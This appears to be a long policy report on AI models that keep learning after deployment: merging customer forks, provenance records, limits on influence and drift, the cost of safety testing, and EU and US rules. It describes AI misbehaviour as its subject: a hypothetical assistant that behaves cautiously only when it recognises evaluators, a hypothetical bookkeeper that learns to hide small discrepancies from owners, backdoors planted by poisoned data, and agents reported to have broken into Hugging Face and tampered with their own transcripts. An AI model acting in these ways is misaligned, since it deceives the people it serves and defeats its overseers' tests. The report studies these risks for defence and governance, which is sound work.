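A provenance record lists the forks that went into each merge and, for each fork, the starting checkpoint, the training sessions, and the versions of the filter and reward in use. The company has to find a bad lesson by other means, but the record then helps it trace the lesson to its source and repeat the merge without that source.

Privacy rules can hide what an inspector most needs. If a contract requires the company to delete sessions after 30 days, an inspector who arrives on day 40 finds only a list of deleted sessions. Secure aggregation hides even more, because each contributor adds a random number to its update and these numbers cancel out in the total. The bakery might turn a change of 0.4 into 7.4 by adding 7, while the hardware shop turns −0.1 into −7.1 by subtracting 7. The server can compute the total change, 0.3, but not what either shop contributed.

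*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) accepts this limit and checks only the combined model. Contributors test it on their own data and report the results, which the server uses to update the reputations of those who took part in the previous round. The server then invites the contributors with the best reputations to train the next version. But a backdoor that leaves ordinary work unchanged would not worsen anyone's results, so the contributor who planted it could keep a good reputation. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) looks for signs of malice in each contributor's adapter and suppresses the suspicious ones. This requires access to the individual updates that secure aggregation hides, so a company has to decide how much privacy to give up for a closer check.

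Filters can control what the model learns, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could spread a harmful lesson over many sessions that each look harmless. A customer who pays to fine-tune a model today uploads the whole dataset, so a filter can examine it all at once, whereas a continual learner's data arrives one piece at a time. If the agent stores its lessons as text, the filter can also examine what the agent kept. The company could also withhold an update whenever a monitor rejects the agent's output. It would have to keep the monitor's scores away from the agent, or training could teach the agent to get past the monitor.

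A limit on influence shrinks any contribution that is too large. If Δₖ is the change from fork k, ‖Δₖ‖ is its size and C is the largest size allowed, the company uses

Δₖ′ = Δₖ × min(1, C / ‖Δₖ‖)

If each fork's change is scaled down to a maximum size C before averaging, a change ten times too large shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one fork among 10,000 with equal weight can move the average by at most C / 10,000. Somebody with 500 accounts would still get 500 shares, so the limit should apply to owners, not accounts. Even a small share may be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only 250 documents. The limit also doesn't stop the model from learning a bad habit that thousands of honest customers reward.

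A cap on distance keeps the merged model close to the last checkpoint that passed a full test. The company could measure the distance in weights, but a small change in weights can alter behaviour a lot. A common measure of the change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = average over prompts x of Σₐ π(a | x) log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

Here π(a | x) is the merged model's probability of giving answer a to prompt x, and π₀(a | x) is the tested model's. Suppose a harmless lesson raises the chance of splitting an invoice from 20% to 27%. The divergence on such prompts is 0.014, which adds 0.00014 to the average if one prompt in a hundred is of this kind. Now suppose a backdoor raises the chance of some answer from 0.1% to 100%, but only on one prompt in a million. This adds about 0.000007 to the average. The harmless lesson uses 20 times as much of the allowance as the backdoor,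 so a cap on the average limits broad drift but is nearly useless against a rare trigger.

If the company compares each version only with the previous night's, a model could take 365 small steps in the same direction in a year and pass every time. Measuring change from the tested checkpoint prevents this, but the total change eventually reaches the cap, and the company then has to run another full test or stop the learning.

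Staged release gives the new version to a few customers first, while a comparison group stays on the tested checkpoint. This catches faults that appear within hours, but not those that only an audit a year later would find. After a fault appears, rollback restores the old weights, but it can't withdraw a tax return the bookkeeper has already filed, and it doesn't delete any notes the bad version wrote.

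### One night with 10,000 forks

A hypothetical company, Tillbrook, sells the AI bookkeeper to 12,000 firms, 10,000 of which let it train on their sessions. Every evening, Tillbrook trains an adapter for each of those 10,000 on the day's work and merges the adapters into the shared weights. All 12,000 firms move to the merged model the next day, and facts about a single firm stay in that firm's notes. Tonight's merge is the tenth since Tillbrook's last full test.

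At six on Wednesday evening, the day's 400,000 sessions arrive. Software removes bank details, drops the sessions of a firm that has just withdrawn consent, and records where the rest came from. A monitor flags 4,000 sessions as suspicious. Staff have time to read 200 of them, and Tillbrook excludes all 4,000 from training.

The adapters are ready by ten. A restaurant chain owns 500 of the forks, or 5% of the total, and Tillbrook reduces its share to 1%. Another customer pasted the same instruction thousands of times, which produced a change 30 times the limit, so the program shrinks it.

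None of this stops the bookkeeper from learning the habit that matters, which is booking small differences between a till and a bank statement as "miscellaneous" without telling the owner. Owners dislike questions about small sums and approve these entries faster. In 40% of the forks, the day's training raises the weight behind this habit by 0.4, so the merge raises it by 0.16. The same increase has happened every night since the full test. Under the logistic function from the earlier invoice example, the habit has grown from 5% of such cases to 18%, and tonight's merge takes it to 21%.

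The merge finishes by midnight, the tests run until four, and the new version passes. The change from 18% to 21% is small enough to look like chance. The habit also stays under the distance cap, because small differences come up in only one prompt in a hundred. It adds 0.0015 to the average distance, and Tillbrook allows 0.05.

At six on Thursday morning, Tillbrook gives the new version of the bookkeeper to 120 firms. Another 120 have stayed on the tested checkpoint throughout. Every Thursday, accountants recheck how the bookkeeper handled one small difference at each of the 240 firms. Last week they found nine silent entries in the group with the new version and six in the comparison group, a gap that could easily have been chance. This week the first group has 25 and the comparison group still has six. A daily comparison would probably have exposed the habit several days earlier.

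At noon, Tillbrook cancels the release. Going back one night would leave the habit at 18%, and the provenance record traces it to about 4,000 ordinary firms rather than a single source. So Tillbrook restores the checkpoint from before the ten merges and loses everything else the model has learned since. It changes the reward to penalise silent entries and starts retraining on the sessions it still has. Some customers have had their sessions deleted, so it can't recover everything the model learned.

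Staff also search the notes for advice such as "small differences go to miscellaneous", because the restored model would read and might follow it. If each firm had one small difference a day, the customers' books now contain about 6,600 more silent entries than the tested version would have made, and rolling back the weights doesn't correct any of them.

### Learning in-house, selling snapshots

A company could avoid nightly releases by letting its agents learn only in-house and selling fixed snapshots of them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible for agents whose weights can change without limit. The company would release a new snapshot as often as it could test one thoroughly, and only trusted partners with hard research problems would use the agents that are still learning.

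Selling frozen snapshots of the learner makes the ordinary release test useful again, because customers use exactly the weights that evaluators tested. But the learner itself keeps changing. If the company takes a snapshot every three months and tests it for one month, the learner is always between one and four months ahead of the version on sale. In a research loop running ten times faster than before, four months would produce more than three years of progress at the old pace.

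*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why outsiders might not notice. Internal systems may change faster than products because no customers need a stable version. Regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which systems exist inside a company or what those systems can do. The learner might even work out how to evade the company's safeguards if it can access information about them.

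The most useful check here is on the learner's permissions. The company could require a new test whenever the learner has changed by a set amount since its last tested checkpoint, and again before it gets access to anything new, such as the code that trains its successor. An inspector would need the merge records and the permission list, and the company would have to accept interruptions to some of its most valuable work.

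The company might not keep the learner in-house for long. If Reed is right about the value of practice, selling only snapshots would deprive the learner of experience in most jobs. Rivals might also release open-weight models that learn without limits, which would pressure the company to do the same.

### Merging without a central operator

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it and publish the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, like the version before it, is based on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot doesn't run the product, so an inspector concerned about Composer's live training would have to go to Cursor. Other models trained from open weights may have no company behind them that an inspector could go to.

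Suppose instead that 300 accounting firms each train their own copy of an open model and exchange adapters on a public website. Each firm merges the ones it likes, so there are soon 300 different models. Nobody can inspect all the sessions or delay a release for everyone. If an adapter turns out to be harmful, its author can publish a warning, but each firm has to remove it separately. This network would probably pool experience less efficiently than a single company, because its members merge different adapters at different times. It is therefore a less likely route to a takeoff, but much harder to stop.

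The website is the best remaining place for a check. It could require every upload to name the base model and adapters that went into it, scan new adapters, and take down harmful ones. Because averaging is simple arithmetic, anyone with the named models and adapters could repeat a merge and confirm that it produces the published weights. This would expose a false list, but it would not show whether anything on the list is harmful. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* recommends taking models from trusted sources, such as the official repositories of large technology companies. Each firm would still need to test its own merged model. Cloud providers could watch for large training jobs, but they would not see a firm training an adapter for a small model on its own hardware.

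The original developer's last opportunity to add checks is before publishing the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites research suggesting that removing dangerous material from the training data is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune an open model for harmful uses. This would protect much less against a continual learner, which could pick up the missing material after release. If such an agent kept its lessons and personality in text files, it could also pass them to a new agent by copying the files, without anyone merging weights.

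## Testing a model that keeps changing

Before a release, evaluators question a model, score its answers and write a report. The report is useful because customers get the version that the evaluators tested. If the model learns on the job, the version in use diverges from the tested one. If each customer also has a private fork or memory, the versions diverge from one another too.

### What a safety test takes for granted

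Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe an AI system's response to a request x as a random draw from

p(response | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state, which includes its weights, its memories and the conversation so far. If the weights are fixed and there is no memory, every session starts from the same z, so a test of one copy in January also covers every other copy in June. Once z depends on experience, the same question about a flour invoice can get one answer at the bakery, another at the hardware shop and a third at the bakery a month later. Stored notes are enough to cause this, so assistants with a memory already break the assumption even when their weights stay fixed.

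The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws, and writes secure code. If its weights were fixed, those results would hold until the next version, but its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it could learn a lot about attacks from security researchers who discuss flaws for good reasons. It could also learn to give in when users object to a refusal, because many of them have honest purposes. And it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal this last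 change, because CodeBot would still pass.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how quickly a test report goes out of date. Stephanie Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* lists the methods that continual learning would affect. Model cards, which developers publish to describe a model's abilities and risks, rely on benchmarks and on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures. Both test a single version of the model. The usual ways of training a model to behave well, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also start from a fixed base model, and Chan considers them too expensive to repeat continually. A company could therefore find that its model had lost some of its safety training and have no cheap way to redo it, though smaller daily corrections might still be affordable.

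### How safety changes as experience builds up

Most experiments on this question have tested agents that store experience outside their weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household every 20 steps. Attacks on them soon succeeded much more often, although every experience in their memory came from a harmless task. No model returned to its original level of safety, and the decline continued in runs of more than 800 steps. The decline came later in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which ran an agent through 100 rounds of a simulated service job. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so an evaluator who tested it at rounds 25 and 50 would have found nothing wrong.

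A rise in failures doesn't by itself show that memory caused it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an employee's mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Failures accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails grew more sensitive as the collapse approached.

The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They loaded the first 200 interactions into an agent's memory, asked it 40 questions without letting it store anything new, and repeated this after every further 200 interactions. They also put each question to the same model with no memory. They counted a failure only if it appeared with memory but not without it, and used material from the memory. In a typical case, an assistant at a medical practice might copy one diabetic patient's records into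 a reply to another.

In two simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, failure rates reached 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that kept only recent material. These rates depend on the questions chosen, and the harder set consisted of questions that had already caused failures in a pilot, so the rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The comparison over time is still good evidence that an agent can become less safe without an attacker or any change to its weights.

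### How many clean tests it takes

If a model fails in a share p of sessions, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That still allows up to 400 failures a day at Tillbrook, the imaginary company whose bookkeeper handles 400,000 sessions daily.

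Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a faulty model would pass existing benchmarks. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would almost always expose a model that fails 1% of the time, but a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tests, or about 300,000 if the model fails once in 100,000 sessions.

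Benchmarks usually provide less evidence than their number of prompts suggests. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat similar prompts alike. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 3,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. Kaur also found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' requests. Many jobs also take more than one step, which raises the chance of a failure. If each step of a 100-step job independently had a 0.1% chance of failure, nearly 10% of jobs would include a failure.

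For a model with fixed weights, the company runs the 3,000 tests once per release. With a new checkpoint every five hours, as at Cursor, it would need to run about 14,400 tests a day to keep the same bound. If 10,000 customers each had their own fork, it would need to run 30 million tests per round.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call testing after every learning step infeasible for systems that change often and separately for each user. This is convincing for forks but less so for a single shared model. At an assumed price of one cent per short automated test, 14,400 tests would cost $144 a day, while 30 million would cost $300,000 per round. Long agent tasks would cost far more. In one of Stephanie Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would create 720,000 versions a day and require more than two billion tests.

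Repeated tests of a shared model also accumulate evidence about it. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000 and persists from one checkpoint to the next. A round of 3,000 tests has only a 26% chance of finding it, but ten rounds with fresh questions, which take about two days, have a 95% chance. Evidence doesn't accumulate in this way when each test is of a different fork. If the company gave one test each to 3,000 of its 10,000 forks, it could estimate their average failure rate but would have a 70% chance of missing a single fork that failed in every session.

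### Choosing when to retest

A company that tests every checkpoint can catch a sudden fault before it reaches customers. But it will miss faults that its tests don't cover, and repeated testing can make this worse. The Oxford essay and Stephanie Chan both warn that a model might learn from the tests. The company can prevent direct learning by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting that copy. Even so, it would choose among some 1,750 checkpoints a year based on their results on similar tests, and its engineers would adjust the training until checkpoints passed. This favours versions that do well on those tests, whether or not they are safer.

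Short checks on updates can also be poor predictors of performance on new tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that write lasting instructions for themselves. The check used to decide whether to keep an update agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Accepting fewer updates reduced setbacks but didn't make the check more accurate. Rejecting an update can also do harm, for example by leaving an outdated rule in place.

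A test of accuracy alone can miss new risks in a model that keeps learning. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026), some agents learned to look up more information, which went along with better work but also with more exposure to material that an attacker controlled.

Testing at fixed intervals costs much less, but customers use the untested versions in between. Suppose Tillbrook runs a full test once a month, and a fault that affects 1% of sessions appears at a random time. On average, it would affect about 60,000 sessions before the next test, which might still miss it.

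The company could instead retest after a set amount of change, for example when the model nears a cap on its distance from the last tested checkpoint. This requires fewer tests while the model is stable, but the company needs a reliable measure of change. *RADE* suggests measuring the share of saved requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the outcome changes on 12 out of 1,000 requests, staff can read those 12. The measure misses changes in an answer's content. At Tillbrook, the bookkeeper learned to book small differences as "miscellaneous" without telling the owner. If the versions from before and after it learned this both posted an entry for the same request, the measure would count the outcome as unchanged.

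In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested how small a change in behaviour a questionnaire can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share of harmful ones. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measured whether a model declined resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. Each model answered the whole questionnaire twice to show how much the results varied by chance.

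The smallest change the questionnaire could reliably detect was about 3 percentage points in the best case, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so getting from 3 points to below 1 would take more than 270 questions, or more than 1,620 prompts counting every wording of each question. Combining different traits into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven traits didn't move even though two of them had clearly shifted.

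Testing a model in only one setting can miss an even larger change. One model trained on 75% harmful answers scored almost the same as a version trained only on correct answers, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. A company that tested only the default setting would have seen no reason to run a full test. Few deployed models would learn from data that bad, but with reasoning off, the score fell by about 5 points even when only a quarter of the answers were harmful.

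### Testing the learning process

The company could also test how the model changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose doing this before release in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a system can learn without affecting real customers:

1. Evaluators start many copies from the same version and give each a long series of simulated sessions. They script some sessions, use simulated users who react to the system in others, and sometimes let the system choose what to do next. Some of the series imitate attackers.
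2. After each round of feedback, every copy learns as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch learning off and test the copy's abilities and behaviour.
4. They use the results to estimate how often ordinary work leads to harmful behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.
5. They train a separate program, called a predictive monitor, on the records. After release, it forecasts how a real copy will behave from the copy's current state and the work it is about to do.

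If a forecast looks bad or becomes too uncertain, the developer can pause the learning or undo some of it. To test the AI bookkeeper, evaluators could simulate bakeries whose owners approve entries without reading them, and see whether the copies start to hide discrepancies. They could then look for early signs of this at real firms.

No experiment has tested this proposal, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways it could fail. Small differences could grow quickly, as they do in weather systems, so that two nearly identical copies end up behaving very differently and long forecasts become useless. Or the system could have several stable patterns of behaviour, some of which the trials never reach. A copy that saves a bad rule, follows it and then treats its own past entries as further support might be hard to correct. One pair of diverging copies would show that the first problem exists,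 but no number of well-behaved copies can rule out either problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict and to limit how much experience a system accumulates between tests.

The sampling problem also returns, because each whole history now counts as one sample. If a model behaved well for three months with each of 100 simulated customers, up to 3% of histories could still go wrong, or 300 out of 10,000 forks. Asking more questions at the end of each trial would tell evaluators more about those 100 histories but wouldn't increase the sample size.

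US regulators already review the process for changing some medical software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and validate them, and what effects they expect. After the FDA reviews the plan as part of its decision on the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. This suits changes the manufacturer can list in advance. Tillbrook could describe how its merge works, but it couldn't predict everything its customers will teach the model.

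Months of memory are especially hard to simulate because an agent's actions affect what happens to it next. If the bookkeeper asks about an invoice in January, the owner may explain the café's share, and that answer affects how the bookkeeper handles February's books. A bookkeeper that never asks will form different memories. Evaluators can't fix this by giving the second bookkeeper the emails the owner sent to the first, because the owner would have written different ones. They need simulated owners who react believably for months, along with banks, suppliers and an auditor who finds mistakes a year later.

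With permission, the company could copy real customers' memories and test those copies, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with simulated ones. This would show the state an agent had reached, but only after months with customers. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of past interactions, failures still generally rose as memory grew. Evaluators who simulate deployment may therefore not need to reproduce the exact order of events, although order made a large difference for one memory design.

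| When to test | Amount of testing | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | 14,400 tests a day for one shared model, or 30 million a round for 10,000 forks | Rare faults, slow outcomes and anything outside the questions |
| At fixed intervals | 3,000 tests a month for a monthly test of one model | Faults that appear and do harm between tests |
| After a set amount of change | A small check each round, and a full test when it passes the limit | Changes that the measure can't detect |
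| The learning process | Many long trials before release and whenever the process changes | Rare histories and experiences unlike those in the trials |

### How far automation lowers the cost

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI can test a new model without writing most of the test questions by hand. A program takes a real conversation with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades that reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the method's forecasts with what happened after each release.

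When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a conventional set of difficult prompts. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked a model to pick out evaluations, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional ones as tests but only about 5% of replayed conversations, the same share as for real conversations. This would make it harder for a model like CodeBot to behave well only during tests.

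One forecast, about a model's habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, was wrong by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product. Such differences are a serious problem for agents, whose actions depend on files, accounts and other services. In a separate experiment with coding agents, the researchers had a model simulate the responses of the agents' tools. When they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and records of similar tool calls, another model could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI had saved the full state of the code for those runs. A similar test of the bookkeeper would need the bakery's books and notes as they stood on the day.

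Automation makes each test cheaper but doesn't change how many tests are needed to show that a failure rate is below a given level. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations. They can use public ones, but in the study, using public conversations instead raised the average error of the forecasts from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

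Some methods are designed to get more information from each test. Counting failures treats every safe answer alike, even if the model came close to giving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead gives each query a risk score and uses the pattern of scores to predict the worst results among far more queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar idea on 7,725 harmful queries, using 30% of them to predict the risk from the rest, and the predictions were reliable. But the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, split at random, so both groups contained much the same requests. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work after a model had started serving new customers or doing new kinds of work.

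Checks inside the model could take even fewer resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests finding the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests and checking after every update that they still work. Kaplan's results offer some support for this, because internal measurements shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data rose, even while the model's answers looked normal. But there are no reliable tools yet for tracking such features through millions of updates.

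For now, a company with one shared model could afford to run a few thousand short automated tests on every checkpoint and examine the model at greater length after a large change or a set number of weeks. With 10,000 forks, it could only screen each one briefly. Thirty tests per fork would mean 300,000 tests, or $3,000 at a cent each. This would catch 96% of the forks that fail in 10% of their sessions, but only 26% of those that fail in 1%.

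## Applying rules written for models that stay fixed

A company that tests every checkpoint still has to decide what to tell regulators, and when. Most current rules tie reporting to an event, such as training a large model, releasing it or discovering an incident. A model that learns every night may improve a great deal without such an event, and a company that uses AI for its own research may never release the system that matters most.

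### Why computing thresholds barely register learning on the job

European and American laws use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that such measures will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use.

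A rough calculation supports this. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. Suppose Tillbrook, the imaginary company from the earlier example, trains its bookkeeper on 400,000 sessions a day. If each session has 20,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, a day's training takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations and a year's about 1.8 × 10²⁴. A model that started at half the Californian threshold would take more than 28 years to reach it at this rate. The thresholds therefore cover a model that learns on the job if it was already very large at release, as the leading companies' models probably are, but they would miss a smaller model that became dangerous through practice.

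### The EU AI Act

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

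The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, any training the developer does after the main run belongs to the same model, even after release, so these duties continue while the model learns. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they update their report on their most capable model at least every six months if it has changed, and sooner if they have reason to doubt their earlier safety assessment. The AI Office should therefore hear about a deployment loop, mostly from the company running it, but perhaps only after six months, or about 180 nightly merges.

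This works less well when one company trains another's model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Tillbrook had built its bookkeeper on a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the bookkeeper's learning would take more than nine years to pass that threshold. Until then, nobody would have a model developer's duties for what the bookkeeper learned at work. Wilf-Townsend describes a similar problem with liability. A developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent, whose use caused the change, is the least able of the three to detect it.

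The research loop is harder for the EU to see. The Act exempts research on a model before it reaches the market, and its recitals exclude purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others. The Code partly fills the gap, because signatories assess risks during development and consider whether a model could automate AI research. But the Commission still depends on what companies disclose. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

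The AI Office has since become more active. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and about signs that new models are harder to monitor. In November the AI Office also presented a review of technical developments that included the automation of AI research. But it has limited capacity to check companies' answers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

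### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the law's computing threshold. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

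That last provision matters most for the deployment loop. The law lets the developer choose which earlier version to compare each new one with. If Tillbrook's framework compared each version only with the previous night's, and not with the last one it had reported on, the company might never have to publish another report.

SB 53 covers the research loop more directly than the EU Act does. Large developers have to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, so fast progress alone doesn't count. A company could automate most of its research, judge the danger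 to be low and leave the pace of progress out of its summary.

The duty to report incidents also has gaps. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuries, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, according to Chan and colleagues. Because they were in a test of hacking rather than deception, a regulator could argue that the incident counted. OpenAI could reply that it did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

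New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Companies can already register, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

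New York's law gives the state a little more control than California's does. Under the final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They can submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months only if the state agrees. The responsible office may also consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for figures on research automation or nightly merges without a new law. Registration would reveal little about either loop, since companies mainly have to name their owners and contacts.

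Illinois has passed a third state law on frontier AI, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Federal policy

The US government has so far relied mostly on companies' cooperation. An executive order from June asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). At Cursor's pace, a company would produce 144 versions in 30 days. If the government assessed only the first release, it would miss whatever the model learned later. The assessment also wouldn't cover a model that the company used only internally.

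The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check how it dealt with model updates. On 29 September the administration presented an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) describes the vice president as preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

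A bill published in the House in June would go further, with audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. Because the audits would cover companies instead of single releases, inspectors could in principle examine both learning in deployment and automated AI research. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

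| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would reveal about the research loop | What it would reveal about the deployment loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | Little, unless the company follows the Code or the AI Office asks | Changes to the largest models, up to six months late |
| California SB 53 | In force | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no required figures on pace | Changes that the developer itself considers substantial |
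| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same, plus anything the state adds | The same, plus anything the state adds |
| Federal order of June | Voluntary | Nothing about models that stay internal | The first release |

### What company thresholds measure

AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that should trigger stronger precautions. Their thresholds for automated research are based on either how much research labour a model can replace or how fast AI is improving.

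OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has one of each. A model reaches the "high" level if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "critical" if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its May 2025 version, drew the first line at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The second was two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate within a single year, which Anthropic estimated as a thousandfold rise in effective computing power. (This measure combines more computing with better methods.)

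Suppose a model learned on the job to do accounting, sales and law better than any person but remained a mediocre AI researcher. It would not cross the thresholds for research labour, although it could transform the economy and give its owner great power. It might cross other thresholds, such as those for hacking, if customers' work had taught it the relevant skills and the company tested for them. A model used by many programmers would be more likely to cross the research thresholds, because much of what it learned would apply to AI research.

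Thresholds for the pace of progress suit the deployment loop better, because a company can compare this year's gains with last year's regardless of what caused them. But OpenAI's measure compares generations of models, and a model that improves every night has no clear generations. A company would have to choose two dates and compare the versions in use on each date, with tests that cover more than mathematics and code.

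The timing of repeat tests also matters. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective computing power in risky fields, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition would have applied to a model that improved gradually by learning from customers. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reports should also reveal gradual changes, if they cover the version in use and not only the one Anthropic first tested.

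Even for automated AI research, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR found when reviewing Anthropic's July assessment.

### Three views of what regulators should do

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to lock in a safety regime now. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in ten, and that a law focused on the time just before release would entrench a distinction between before and after release that will soon lose its meaning. If governments insist on checks, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

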